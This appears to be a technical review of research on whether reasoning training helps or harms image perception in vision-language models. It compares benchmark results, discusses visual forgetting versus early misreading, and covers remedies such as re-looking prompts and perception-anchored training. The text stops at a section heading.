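A vision-language model converts an image into tokens before it writes anything. The software divides the image into small square patches, and the vision encoder computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. In Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, a small network then merges each 2×2 block of vectors into one visual token in the language model's input format. The visual tokens enter the language model's context along with the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the older Qwen2.5-VL, whose language model processes image vectors the same way as text vectors.

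The encoder normally processes each image only once. A longer reasoning trace lets the language model use the visual tokens more times, but it adds no detail to them. A model can misread an image because the tokens lack a detail, or because the language model doesn't use a detail that they contain. Text-only reasoning training, such as Qwen3-VL's distillation stage, can affect only the second kind of error.

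Perception errors make up a larger share of a model's errors when it misreads more images, but also when it makes fewer reasoning errors. Only error rates or separate tests of perception can therefore show whether a reasoning-tuned model misreads more.

### Questions about what is visible

The most direct tests suggest that reasoning slightly improves perception. *STEMBIND* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, including five sizes of Qwen3.5, with thinking off and on. It used 2,298 abstract visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, each with questions about what the picture contains, which rule it follows, and which option completes it.

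| Change with thinking on, in percentage points | Perception | Rule | Full puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.4 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +2.8 | −1.4 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.4 | −4.8 | −7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −0.6 | −6.2 | −9.1 |
| Average of all ten models | +1.4 | −3.8 | −6.5 |

Perception scores rose slightly for nine of the ten models, but scores on the rule and on the full puzzle fell for all ten.

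Results on geometry diagrams are similar. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced MATHLENS, a benchmark of 926 geometry problems, each with about seven two-option questions on visible facts, such as which angle is labeled 50°. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on nine of ten kinds of fact and equally well on the tenth. Claude 4 Sonnet also improved on nine, most on identifying quadrilaterals (from 75.3% to 93.7%), but got worse at telling which points lie on the same circle (from 95.0% to 89.4%).

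A model can answer these questions partly by elimination, so they don't measure perception alone. In one example, a base model chose the wrong angle. After fine-tuning on written reasoning, the model wrote that the diagram seemed to have no line between two of the points, which ruled that angle out. The improvement may come from checking answers rather than from seeing more of the image, though the result for a user is the same either way.

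### The right rule, the wrong option

If thinking helps models read the puzzles, something else must explain why they solve fewer of them. For 180 puzzles, He and colleagues compared the traces from both modes of all ten models and labeled the first decisive error in each.

| First decisive error, per 100 puzzles | Thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right rule, applied to the wrong part of the picture | 13.8 | 22.4 |
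| Rule changed partway through | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| No rule stated | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| Drawn to a near-miss option | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Picture misread | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Right option dropped at the last step | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Other | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| All errors | 60.0 | 68.0 |

The largest increase is in what the researchers call correspondence drift. For example, a model might work out that an object moves through a grid's cells in a fixed cycle, then choose an option with the object in the wrong cell.

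Perception errors became rarer on these puzzles, and their share of all errors fell from 15% to 10%. Each trace gets only one label, so correcting a misreading can expose a later mistake that the misreading had hidden. This could explain some of the increase in drift, but not all of it, because the total number of errors also rose.

Drift was also more common in longer thinking traces, at 15.1 per 100 puzzles in the shortest third and 30.4 in the longest. This could be because the model attends less to the image as it writes, but harder puzzles probably lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. The labelers didn't know which mode had produced a trace, but they could often have guessed, since thinking responses were at least ten times as long on average.

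Truncation doesn't explain the loss. The output cap was 32,768 tokens, and no model hit it in more than 5.4% of its thinking responses. Leaving those responses out didn't reverse any of the changes. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each hit the cap in at most 0.4% of theirs. Full puzzles make up about 12% of the benchmark's questions, so even if every cut-off response had been to a full puzzle, at most about 3.4% of these models' puzzles would have been affected. Each model's score fell by more than that.

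The size of the loss is less certain because He et al. ran all models at temperature 0, which makes many reasoning models prone to loops and may have put the thinking modes at a disadvantage.

Some of the published figures also don't fit together. Grok's scores match a test on 345 puzzles. Only 21 of those test continuing a visual style, so one answer in that category is worth 4.8 points, yet the listed change with thinking on is 3.5 points. Full-puzzle scores also fell in all nine categories for all ten models, which is surprisingly regular for samples of this size. The fall in puzzle scores and the small rise in perception should both count as provisional until somebody repeats the experiment.

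#### Adding the missing steps to the prompt

A separate experiment tested which information the models lacked. He and colleagues gave seven Qwen3.5 models, with thinking off, a growing set of verified notes on each puzzle:

| Notes in the prompt | Average score on full puzzles |
| --- | --- |
| None | 36.0% |
| What the picture contains | 30.0% |
| + the rule | 38.1% |
| + how the rule applies to the options | 49.0% |
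| + a description of the correct answer | 53.4% |

An accurate description of the picture lowered the score, and an irrelevant one lowered it further, to 26.7%. Extra text therefore seems to distract these models, and the accurate description only partly made up for the distraction. Notes on how the rule applies to the options raised the score the most, which fits the diagnosis that the models struggle to connect a rule to the picture.

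In the last row, the prompt described the correct answer, so the model only had to find the matching option, but it still failed almost half the time. Some of the errors that He and colleagues attribute to applying a rule may therefore come from failing to see clearly how the options differ.

### Geometry problems with and without the diagram

MATHLENS separates perception from reasoning by testing the same problem in three ways. A model answers questions about visible facts, solves the problem from a complete written description, and solves it from the diagram. If it passes the first two tests but fails the third, Chung and colleagues count this as a failure to combine perception and reasoning.

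These tests covered published models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at several stages of training. The four models below all began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 38.9% when given the description and 33.2% when given the diagram.

| Model | Training so far | From the description | From the diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revisual-R1 | SFT on text only | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Revisual-R1 | + reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 45.8% |
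| OVR | SFT on text only | 66.2% | 38.7% |
| OVR | + reinforcement learning | 70.4% | 43.7% |
| Vision-R1 | SFT on problems with images | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Vision-R1 | + reinforcement learning | 48.6% | 36.0% |
| VL-Rethinker | Reinforcement learning only | 41.1% | 35.7% |

SFT on text-only reasoning raised scores by 23 to 27 points when the models worked from a text description, but by only about 6 when they worked from the diagram. The models had learned a lot of geometry that they couldn't yet apply to a picture. Reinforcement learning on problems with images then added 5 to 7 points on diagrams. It hardly changed Revisual-R1's score on descriptions, so most of that model's gain on diagrams must come from better perception or better use of what it perceives.

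SFT on problems with images made Vision-R1 worse at both. The cause may be the training data, whose reasoning traces averaged about 820 tokens, compared with about 8,200 in a text-only mathematics dataset that Chung and colleagues examined. "Reasoning training" should therefore not be treated as one thing when discussing its effect on vision.

Chung and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of problems on which a model failed both the perception questions and the written version. Many of these problems then became failures to combine the two. This is partly due to how that category is defined, since a problem can enter it only once the model passes both separate tests. The category probably also includes some hidden perception errors, because each perception question has two options and a model that can't see a fact still has a 50% chance of guessing it.

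Text-only SFT improved many of the perception scores. The researchers suggest that the models learned to reconsider their first reading. Phrases such as "Wait" were more common in answers that had become correct after training than in answers that were correct both before and after. This is weak evidence, because the second group contains easier questions, which require less reconsideration.

Reinforcement learning also made answers more stable when the researchers flipped, rotated or relabeled the diagrams. VL-Rethinker's answers to two versions of a problem agreed 37.3% of the time, up from 31.0%. SFT on problems with images lowered Vision-R1's agreement rate to 21.1%. The models differ in training data as well as method, so comparisons between them are rough. Each model's change from one training stage to the next is more informative.

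Turning thinking on also helped with the diagrams themselves, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 69.2% to 72.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 61.2% to 64.4%. So the drop on abstract puzzles doesn't extend to every task that combines a picture with multi-step reasoning.

### Counting blocks and colors

The effect of reasoning on how models perceive three-dimensional objects depends on the question. In a test from October 2026, twelve open-weight models were shown objects made of 10 to 15 blocks, each from two opposite sides. In thinking mode, the models could reason for up to 1,024 tokens.

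| Question about the object | Thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it fit into a given container? | 58.8% | 72.6% |
| How many different colors does it have? | 27.1% | 41.0% |
| How many blocks does it have? | 29.2% | 20.2% |
| How many blocks of each color does it have? | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Thinking raised scores by 13.9 points on counting colors and lowered them by 8.9 points on counting blocks. It made almost no difference on giving the exact count for every color, a task on which people scored 93.3%. However, the thinking prompts explained how to break each task into steps, while the non-thinking prompts were short, so the table shows the combined effect of reasoning and instructions.

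A larger thinking budget didn't restore accuracy at counting blocks. The two largest models averaged 37.4% without thinking, 20.7% with 1,024 tokens, 20.3% with 2,048 and 19.8% with 4,096. Even 4,096 tokens may have been too few. One of the two models, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote over 10,000 tokens per thinking response in the experiments by He and colleagues, and answering from an unfinished trace can be worse than not reasoning at all.

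The traces suggest why thinking helps with some questions. A model can count colors by listing each new one. To count blocks, it must work out which blocks appear in both views, and in the traces it kept returning to that problem without solving it. In a manual review, 42 of 44 traces with wrong answers contained a misreading of the image. Without a matching review of answers given with thinking off, we can't tell whether thinking made misreadings more common.

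Qwen3.5-27B fails to count blocks of each color mostly because its language model hasn't learned to use the encoder's visual tokens for this task. Those tokens contain much of the necessary information. A small network trained to read them recovered the exact counts for 65.0% of the objects, while the model itself gave the right counts for 3.0%. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 examples raised the model's score to 68.6%.

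### Rooms on video

Reasoning-tuned models scored slightly lower than their chat versions on a test of understanding indoor spaces from video. In *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL at four sizes. The test had 1,555 multiple-choice questions about 134 indoor videos filmed from a walking person's point of view. The Thinking version averaged lower at all four sizes, by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

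The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Average change from Instruct to Thinking | Range across the four pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting objects that meet a condition | +0.4 | −0.6 to +1.5 |
| Following a route through the room | −0.1 | −4.2 to +2.3 |
| Inferring the layout | −2.2 | −4.8 to −0.5 |
| Linking objects by function, such as a remote and its television | +3.2 | +0.4 to +5.4 |
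| Planning how to operate a device | −9.1 | −14.2 to −1.7 |
| Finding the cause of a fault | −4.9 | −12.8 to +4.7 |

The last two tasks, operating and repairing devices, account for the whole deficit. On the other four, the Thinking version's average was within a point of its chat counterpart's in every pair. Operating and repairing devices often requires facts from the manual, and these models had to answer from memory, while some of the commercial models could search the web. The two tasks also appear to have only 113 and 86 questions, judging by their published percentages, so a few answers can move a score by several points. The lower overall average is therefore poor evidence of weaker vision.

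Zhang and colleagues say there was no improvement because the benefits of reinforcement learning don't carry over from mathematics to spatial tasks. Their comparison can't isolate that cause, because the Thinking and Instruct versions also differ in their supervised fine-tuning data.

They also looked at questions that the Instruct version got right and the Thinking version got wrong. The Thinking traces on these questions were longer than that model's average, by 41% for the largest model, 12% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 22% for the smallest. The researchers attribute the errors to excessive reasoning that drifts away from the evidence. A better test would compare these traces with those for questions that only the Thinking version got right. If both sets were equally long, the extra length would suggest that the two versions disagree on difficult questions, rather than that longer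 reasoning causes errors.

### Tasks that words can carry

A reasoning trace consists of words, and words preserve some kinds of visual information better than others. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 detailed captions it had written itself in place of the videos. Its counting score barely changed, at 57.2% with captions and 58.4% with video, but its scores on following routes and inferring layouts fell by 26 to 31 points. General captions can leave out what a particular question needs, but the difference between the tasks is still large enough to take seriously.

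Many visual questions can be answered with little more than a description of the image. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) estimates that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 36.7% of 1,000 sampled questions correctly without its reasoning stage. The test replaced each image with the model's own written description of it. On such questions, a long reasoning trace adds little and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

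This helps explain which tasks gain from reasoning. Reasoning improves accuracy when models can turn what they see into a list of facts and work from that list, as in geometry, counting colors or linking a remote to its television. It adds little or lowers accuracy when they have to keep track of positions, as in inferring a room's layout, counting blocks across two views or matching a rule to the right cell of a puzzle.

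Reasoning tuning therefore doesn't always make perception worse. Reasoning usually helps a little on questions that only ask what is visible, and reinforcement learning on problems with images improved perception in the geometry tests. The losses come mostly from how the language model uses the image during a long chain of reasoning. They might look like poor perception to a user, but a better vision encoder alone probably wouldn't fix them.

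## Why does long reasoning lose track of the image, and what helps?

The best-known explanation is visual forgetting, in which the model relies more on its own text and less on the image as its reasoning gets longer. Tian, Zou and colleagues argue in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that this is why long reasoning leads models to misread images.

*Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) explains that the number of visual tokens at the start of the context stays fixed, while the text grows with every token the model writes. At each step, the network divides its attention, a set of weights that add up to 1, among all earlier tokens. If it spread attention evenly, an image of 1,000 tokens with a 100-token question would get 91% of it before the reasoning starts, 71% after 300 tokens of reasoning and 11% after 8,000. Real networks don't spread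 attention evenly, but the image's share will tend to fall even when nothing is going wrong.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Tian and colleagues tested three reasoning-tuned models made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They interrupted each reasoning trace at a comma, full stop or line break, added a note that time was up, and had the model answer immediately. Accuracy rose over the first part of the trace and then leveled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it then fell more than 2 points from its peak, nearly cancelling the benefit of reasoning.

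In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, by their main error. Perception errors made up 55.23% and logical errors 33.05%. They called an error recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point, and they put the recoverable perception errors at 32.35%. This is probably a share of all errors, although the wording suggests a share of the perception errors. Tian's slides for the paper give 57.19% for perception errors and 31.87% for recoverable ones, and describe the second figure as over half of the perception errors, which is true only if both are shares of all errors. If the same is true of the paper's figures, about 59% of its perception errors were recoverable.

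"Any earlier stopping point" is a generous standard, because every extra stop gives the model another chance to hit the right answer. HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that wavers once on its way to a wrong answer counts as having known the right one. With a single stop at a fixed point, far fewer errors were recoverable:

| Where the trace stops | Errors recovered |
| --- | --- |
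| 20% of the way through | 4.5% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 7.6% |
| Any of these four points | 15.4% |

These figures also leave out the right answers that stopping early would make wrong. The fall of about 2 points from the peak counts both these and the wrong answers that stopping early would correct, so it is a better guide to how much early stopping could help.

When stopping the reasoning early recovers the right answer, that doesn't always show that the model saw the image better earlier on. One question in the slides asks for the combined profit of the top three American industries in a chart. In its full reasoning, the model adds 7.4, 7.2 and 8.1 to get 22.7, but the right answer is 20.5. When the researchers stopped it after it had written down only the first industry's number, it answered 20.5, so it either took the other two numbers straight from the image or got lucky.

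### Evidence that the image loses influence

Tian and colleagues plotted Vision-R1's attention to the visual tokens for one example, and it fell to almost nothing by the end of the trace. They also inserted simple true or false statements about an image into the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model judged the statements less accurately the later they came, and eventually did little better than guessing. The interruption itself may have confused the model, but this test is more informative than the attention plot because it measures how well the model can use the image.

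*ReMAP* (2026) measures the image's influence more directly. It keeps the text of a finished trace fixed, replaces the image with a blank or shuffled one, and counts how often the model's most probable next token changes. These changes become less frequent later in the trace.

This loss of influence could be harmless. A model that has correctly written down that an angle is 50° can calculate with that number without using the diagram again. The loss causes errors only if the written notes are wrong or leave out something the model needs later.

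The reasoning traces in the early-stopping study were also short. Vision-R1 generated 291 tokens on average, while many released Thinking models generate thousands, so the size of the effect may be quite different in those models.

### Does a model re-read the image when it reflects?

*Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 800 pairs of nearly identical images in which one detail changes the answer to a shared question. The model first answers the question about one image and writes out its reasoning. The researchers then swap in the other image, leave the old reasoning in the conversation and ask the question again. They include a pair only if the model answers correctly for both images when it sees each one separately.

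Their main measure is the visual update rate, the share of responses that match the answer for the current image:

visual update rate = (responses matching the current answer) / (all eligible pairs)

| Model | Instruct | Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0% | 31.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 56.9% | 52.5% |

The Thinking version updated less often in all three model pairs. The gap for Kimi-VL is within the margin of error, since each version had only about 180 eligible image pairs. The two Qwen gaps are far outside the margin of error, although each version again had its own set of eligible image pairs.

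A model that fails to update doesn't always repeat its old answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the old answer only 7.0% of the time, so about 70% of its responses matched neither image. Some of these may be new misreadings, and others may never have reached an answer.

Reuse is much clearer when the model continues its old trace after a sentence about checking the figure again. In that set-up, the 8B Thinking model gave the old answer 56.2% of the time and the new one 15.8%. Its Instruct counterpart gave the old answer 27.6% of the time and the new one 49.5%.

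Users rarely swap images halfway through a conversation, so Fan and colleagues also tested ordinary mistakes. They asked each model to check a question it had got wrong, either with its faulty reasoning still in view or with that reasoning removed:

| Mistakes corrected | Old reasoning kept | Old reasoning removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
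| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

All four models corrected more mistakes without their old notes, and the Thinking models benefited most from losing them.

The damage comes mainly from sentences that contain evidence, such as numbers, visual details and deductions. Across 16 models, deleting these sentences raised the average update rate from 14.3% to 59.5%, while deleting the same amount of other text raised it only to 15.8%. The models also gave the old answer more often when the traces were longer, in 46% of cases with the longest quarter of traces and 31% with the shortest, though harder questions may explain part of that difference.

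These results change the explanation somewhat. A model may have full access to the image and still follow its notes, because the notes already lay out steps toward an answer.

### Misreadings at the start

Forgetting can't explain an error in the first sentence of a trace. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, published in October, found that perception failures typically begin early. GPT-5.5 sorted 8,230 responses from their model, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL:

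| Outcome | Responses | Median tokens | Mean tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all tasks | 4,573 | 214 | 277 |
| Correct, perception tasks | 2,370 | 198 | 201 |
| Correct, reasoning tasks | 2,203 | 260 | 360 |
| Perception failure | 1,758 | 216 | 242 |
| Reasoning failure | 724 | 304.5 | 506 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that traces with perception failures are about as long as correct ones, while traces with reasoning failures are much longer. This is true when the comparison includes all correct traces. But if most perception failures came from perception tasks, it is fairer to compare them with correct traces on those tasks. In that comparison, traces with perception failures have a median length about 9% higher and a mean length about 21% higher, so length may play a small part in these failures.

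In another experiment, Chen and colleagues overtrained the model until its reasoning shrank to a fixed template of about ten tokens. If most misreadings happened because the model forgot the image while reasoning, removing nearly all of the reasoning should have improved perception. Instead, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on perception tasks and by 12.2 points on reasoning tasks. The overtraining may have done other damage, but the result is hard to explain if forgetting is the main cause.

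*From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that failures often start with the first look at the image. Claude Haiku 4.5 attributed 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on three sets of visual mathematics problems to perception errors. The researchers describe a pattern that is more informative than this share, in which the model misreads the image at the first step and builds on the mistake. In their example, it repeats the mistake when it checks the image again.

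Newer models still misread images, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) shows failures shared by leading ones, including GPT-6 Astra. In one example, a model detects a misspelled word in a picture but reports the corrected spelling. The model's initial perception was adequate, but its prior knowledge of text overrode it. According to the paper, its examples don't establish that more reasoning causes errors.

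### Can both explanations be right?

The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Misreading at the start | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First description of the image | Wrong | Right |
| Length of failed traces | About normal | Longer than normal |
| Stopping early | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Showing the image again | Usually gives the same misreading | Helps |

The figures from Tian and colleagues suggest that both are true of the same model. If 32.35 of the 55.23 points of perception errors were recoverable, the other 22.88 points (about 41% of the perception errors) were wrong at every stopping point. Forgetting can't easily explain those errors. It could account for at most the remaining 59%, and the results with a single stop suggest that the true figure is much lower.

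The causes can also work together. For example, a model can misread a number, write it down and then rely on what it wrote when it checks its work. Giving more attention to the image wouldn't necessarily help, because reusing the written number would still be easier than rereading the image. Difficulty reading an image may also make the trace longer, so a link between long traces and misreadings doesn't show that length caused the misreadings.

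*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) proposes testing when a model stops using the image by deleting all visual tokens partway through a response. If a late deletion hardly lowers accuracy, the model was getting little from the image by then. The test doesn't show whether the model had already extracted what it needed or should have kept using the image.

### Asking the model to look again

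The simplest remedies are applied while the model is answering and need no training. Tian and colleagues tried two, each at four points in the reasoning trace. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 0.6 points for both Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker. Showing the image again at lower resolution gained about 1.5 points but gave the model many more tokens to process.

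Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025), in *When to Think and When to Look*, add such reminders only when the model seems uncertain. They first compared ten variants of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on MMMU, taking ten responses per question. Reasoning raised average accuracy at every model size, but in subjects that depend more on recognition, such as history, art and psychology, the versions that answered directly often did as well or better. On one question, the 32B Thinking model failed all ten attempts, while the Instruct version answered correctly with a single token.

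Many of the failed traces were long and ignored the image. Short phrases that refer back to the image were much more common in successful traces. Bi and colleagues therefore monitor the model's uncertainty as it writes and insert such a phrase when the reasoning seems to drift. They can also explore several continuations in parallel and favour those that stay closer to the image.

The method improved accuracy on MMMU and five other benchmarks, with the largest gains in subjects where ordinary reasoning had done badly. It did not increase the share of tokens spent on thinking, although parallel continuations add computation. The timing probably matters a great deal, as it did with the word "Wait" in mathematics.

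A second look won't help if the model repeats its first misreading or relies on what it already wrote. *ReGround* (2026) finds that the benefit depends on how well the model diagnoses its own error. In a small trial by Fan and colleagues, simply asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer again from the current image did not reliably make it more likely to update its answer, and the old answer became 19.5 points more common.

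Blocking the model's access to its old reasoning while it answered again raised the update rate across five Qwen models from 35.3% to 53.6% and cut old answers from 39.2% to 3.7%. But 17.6% of the responses that had already updated correctly no longer did so, and many others matched neither image. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, which probably left some Thinking models without an answer. The method also discards anything useful in the earlier reasoning, and it requires control over the model's internal attention, which users of commercial models don't have.

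### Rewarding use of the image

Tian and colleagues also built a training method against forgetting, called Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO). GPT-5 writes 20 short statements about each training image, half of them true and half false. During training, the software cuts the model's trace at 20 random points and asks it to judge one statement at each. The score for perception is a weighted average:

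R_perc = Σ w_k · s_k / Σ w_k, with w_k = exp(1.5 · a_k / T)

Here s_k is 1 if the model judges statement k correctly and 0 if not, a_k is the position of the cut, and T is the length of the trace. A judgment at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The total reward is:

R = R_acc + R_fmt + 0.1 · R_perc

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the right format. The model receives the perception term only when its final answer is correct, so it can't earn that term just by writing a trivially short trace.

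VAPO raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks to 55.9%, compared with 51.5% for ordinary GRPO on the same data. Training took about half an hour longer than GRPO's 19 hours, and producing the statements took another 38 minutes. A manual check found that roughly 3% of the labels on the statements were wrong. A version in which the model wrote its own statements kept most of the gain.

The method works, but probably not mainly by preventing forgetting. Training on 20 statements per trace instead of one helped short traces (4.8 points) about as much as long ones (4.5 points). In smaller training runs, GRPO averaged 49.0%, compared with 51.8% when all the statements were in the first 60% of the trace and 52.4% when they were in the last 60%, so most of the benefit didn't require late checks. The model seems to have learned to read images better throughout the trace.

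Another experiment is evidence against using attention to measure how well a model uses an image. Directly rewarding attention to the visual tokens gave an average accuracy of 51.8% on six benchmarks, almost the same as GRPO's 51.6% and well below VAPO's 56.0%. This also limits what one can conclude from *Remember-R1* (2026), another reinforcement-learning method. Its model's attention to the image still falls, but more slowly than the base model's.

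### Training perception first

If most misreadings happen at the start, it makes sense to train perception separately. Wu and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning in three stages: perception, reasoning about text, and reasoning about images. For the first stage, a language model writes questions from detailed captions. To select problems of perception rather than reasoning, the researchers keep a question only if a vision model answers it correctly from the caption but fails when given the image.

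They compared this staged training with training on all three kinds of data mixed together, using 930 steps in total for each. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.46 points higher on visual mathematics after the staged training than after the mixed training, and its reasoning traces were 20.8% shorter. The shorter traces fit the idea that a model writes less when it reads the image correctly the first time.

However, the staged runs also trained the vision encoder, while the mixed run left it frozen. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better encoder rather than from separating the stages.

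The order of the stages also made a large difference for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its average on visual mathematics was 37.0% before training and 42.3% with perception first, but only 37.7% with the order disrupted. Using SFT on captions instead of reinforcement learning in the perception stage lowered accuracy on the WeMath benchmark by 8.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The full recipe raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 70.9% to 74.5% on RealWorldQA, which tests perception of everyday scenes, and from 50.9% to 56.1% on WeMath. But accuracy fell by 1.6 points on A-OKVQA, which combines recognition with common knowledge, and stayed about the same on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. The perception stage takes only 90 of the 930 steps, but a developer has to build a separate dataset for it and run it before the reasoning training, so it can't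 easily be used to repair a finished model.

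## Do the gains hold across model families and sizes?

Most experiments on visual forgetting and much of the research on reinforcement learning used models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Gains found in one family may depend on its data or training recipe, so they may not appear in other families. They also may not last as models grow.

### Nine pairs on spatial questions about video

In *OVO-S-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with thinking off and on. Their benchmark has 1,680 multiple-choice questions about 348 videos, including indoor walkthroughs, city tours and drives. Each question comes at a set moment, 8.8 minutes into the video on average, and the model sees 128 frames from the footage up to that point. People score 92.2% and random guessing scores 31.3%. The best of 38 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 59.2%.

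The questions have four levels, which cover the current view (such as which of two objects is closer), something that has left the view, an imagined change or route, and the layout of the whole area, as on a map.

| Change with thinking on, in points | Current view | Earlier footage | Imagined change or route | Map | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.1 | +9.4 | +4.3 | +10.0 | +6.7 |
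| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.5 | +6.3 | +1.5 | +10.0 | +4.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +3.2 | +5.2 | −0.3 | +4.5 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.8 | +3.5 | +2.3 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −1.3 | +6.0 | −1.8 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −7.7 | +1.7 | +3.2 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +1.7 | −1.1 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −4.9 | +4.3 | −6.1 | +1.5 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −1.8 | +0.1 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −2.5 |
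| Mean | −1.0 | +3.9 | −0.4 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

The gain on earlier footage is the only one that holds up well. Eight of the nine pairs improved, and the mean gain stays above 3 points whichever pair is left out. The loss on the current view comes mostly from InternVL3.5-38B, and without that pair the mean change is −0.2 points. Without the two larger Qwen3.5 models, both the map gain and the overall gain disappear.

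Several of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The overall score is an average of the four levels, and each level is an average of three kinds of task, some with few questions. Judging by the published percentages, only 53 questions involve matching a path to a map, yet they make up a third of the map score. By a rough estimate, chance could move an overall difference by about 3 points, so only Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B are clearly ahead with thinking on.

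#### Different families fail differently

GPT-5.4 classified each model's wrong answers with thinking on, except Grok's. In GLM, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, 60–80% of the failures were claims that the video frames didn't support, or answers from general knowledge that cited nothing visible. Qwen3.5 typically failed by using up its 32,000 thinking tokens without giving an answer.

The three Qwen3.5 models left 591 answers unfinished, about 12% of their responses. If they had guessed at random on these instead, their scores would have been 3 to 4 points higher on average. The results therefore probably understate how much reasoning helps Qwen3.5 when it finishes. Li and colleagues don't break down the 591 by model size, so it isn't clear whether unfinished answers explain why the 4B model lost accuracy while the larger two gained.

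Two people checked the labels that the judge, GPT-5.4, gave to 120 traces. They agreed with each other on 103, and GPT-5.4 gave the same label on 84 of those. That agreement is good enough to identify broad differences between families. But the labels don't support the paper's claim that reasoning amplifies spatial errors, because the researchers didn't label any answers given with thinking off.

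On the map questions, GLM and Qwen3-VL answered from general knowledge in 69–85% of their failures. InternVL3.5 more often worked with directions but reversed them, which happened in 27–30% of its failures. A remedy that makes Qwen3-VL use the video more may therefore do little for InternVL3.5.

### What the developers report

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives scores for both variants at six sizes. The table below shows how far the Thinking variant was ahead or behind, in percentage points. (OCRBench scores run to 1,000, so those differences are divided by ten.)

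| Benchmark | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVision (competition mathematics with images) | +14.3 | +8.4 | +8.8 | +5.5 | +6.8 | +8.1 |
| MathVista (easier visual mathematics) | +12.3 | +5.8 | +4.2 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | +10.3 | +10.6 | +6.6 | +7.7 | +2.4 | +4.0 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | +5.6 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +3.7 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
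| DocVQA (questions about documents) | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | −6.6 | −7.3 | −7.7 | −6.4 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| ODinW-13 (locating objects) | −7.4 | −8.8 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −4.8 | −5.4 |
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about video) | −5.9 | −4.1 | −2.8 | −7.1 | −0.3 | −2.7 |

The gains on mathematics and charts appear at every size, but so do the losses on reading text, locating objects and VSI-Bench. The losses are unlikely to be chance, and a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own reasoning models' weaknesses. These losses qualify the earlier finding that thinking slightly helps with simple questions about what is visible. Qwen3-VL's Thinking variants do well enough on everyday scenes but worse when they must transcribe text or give exact positions.

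Alibaba says it generally capped output at 32,768 tokens on text-only tests, but at 81,920 for the Thinking models on two mathematics competitions and one programming benchmark. It doesn't give the caps for image tests, so truncation may account for part of the losses, though reading a sign in an image seldom takes tens of thousands of tokens. The report also lists much higher Instruct scores on V* and HRBench, two tests of fine visual detail, but those scores can't be used to compare the variants because only the Instruct models used image tools on these tests.

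#### The loss on reading text is not general

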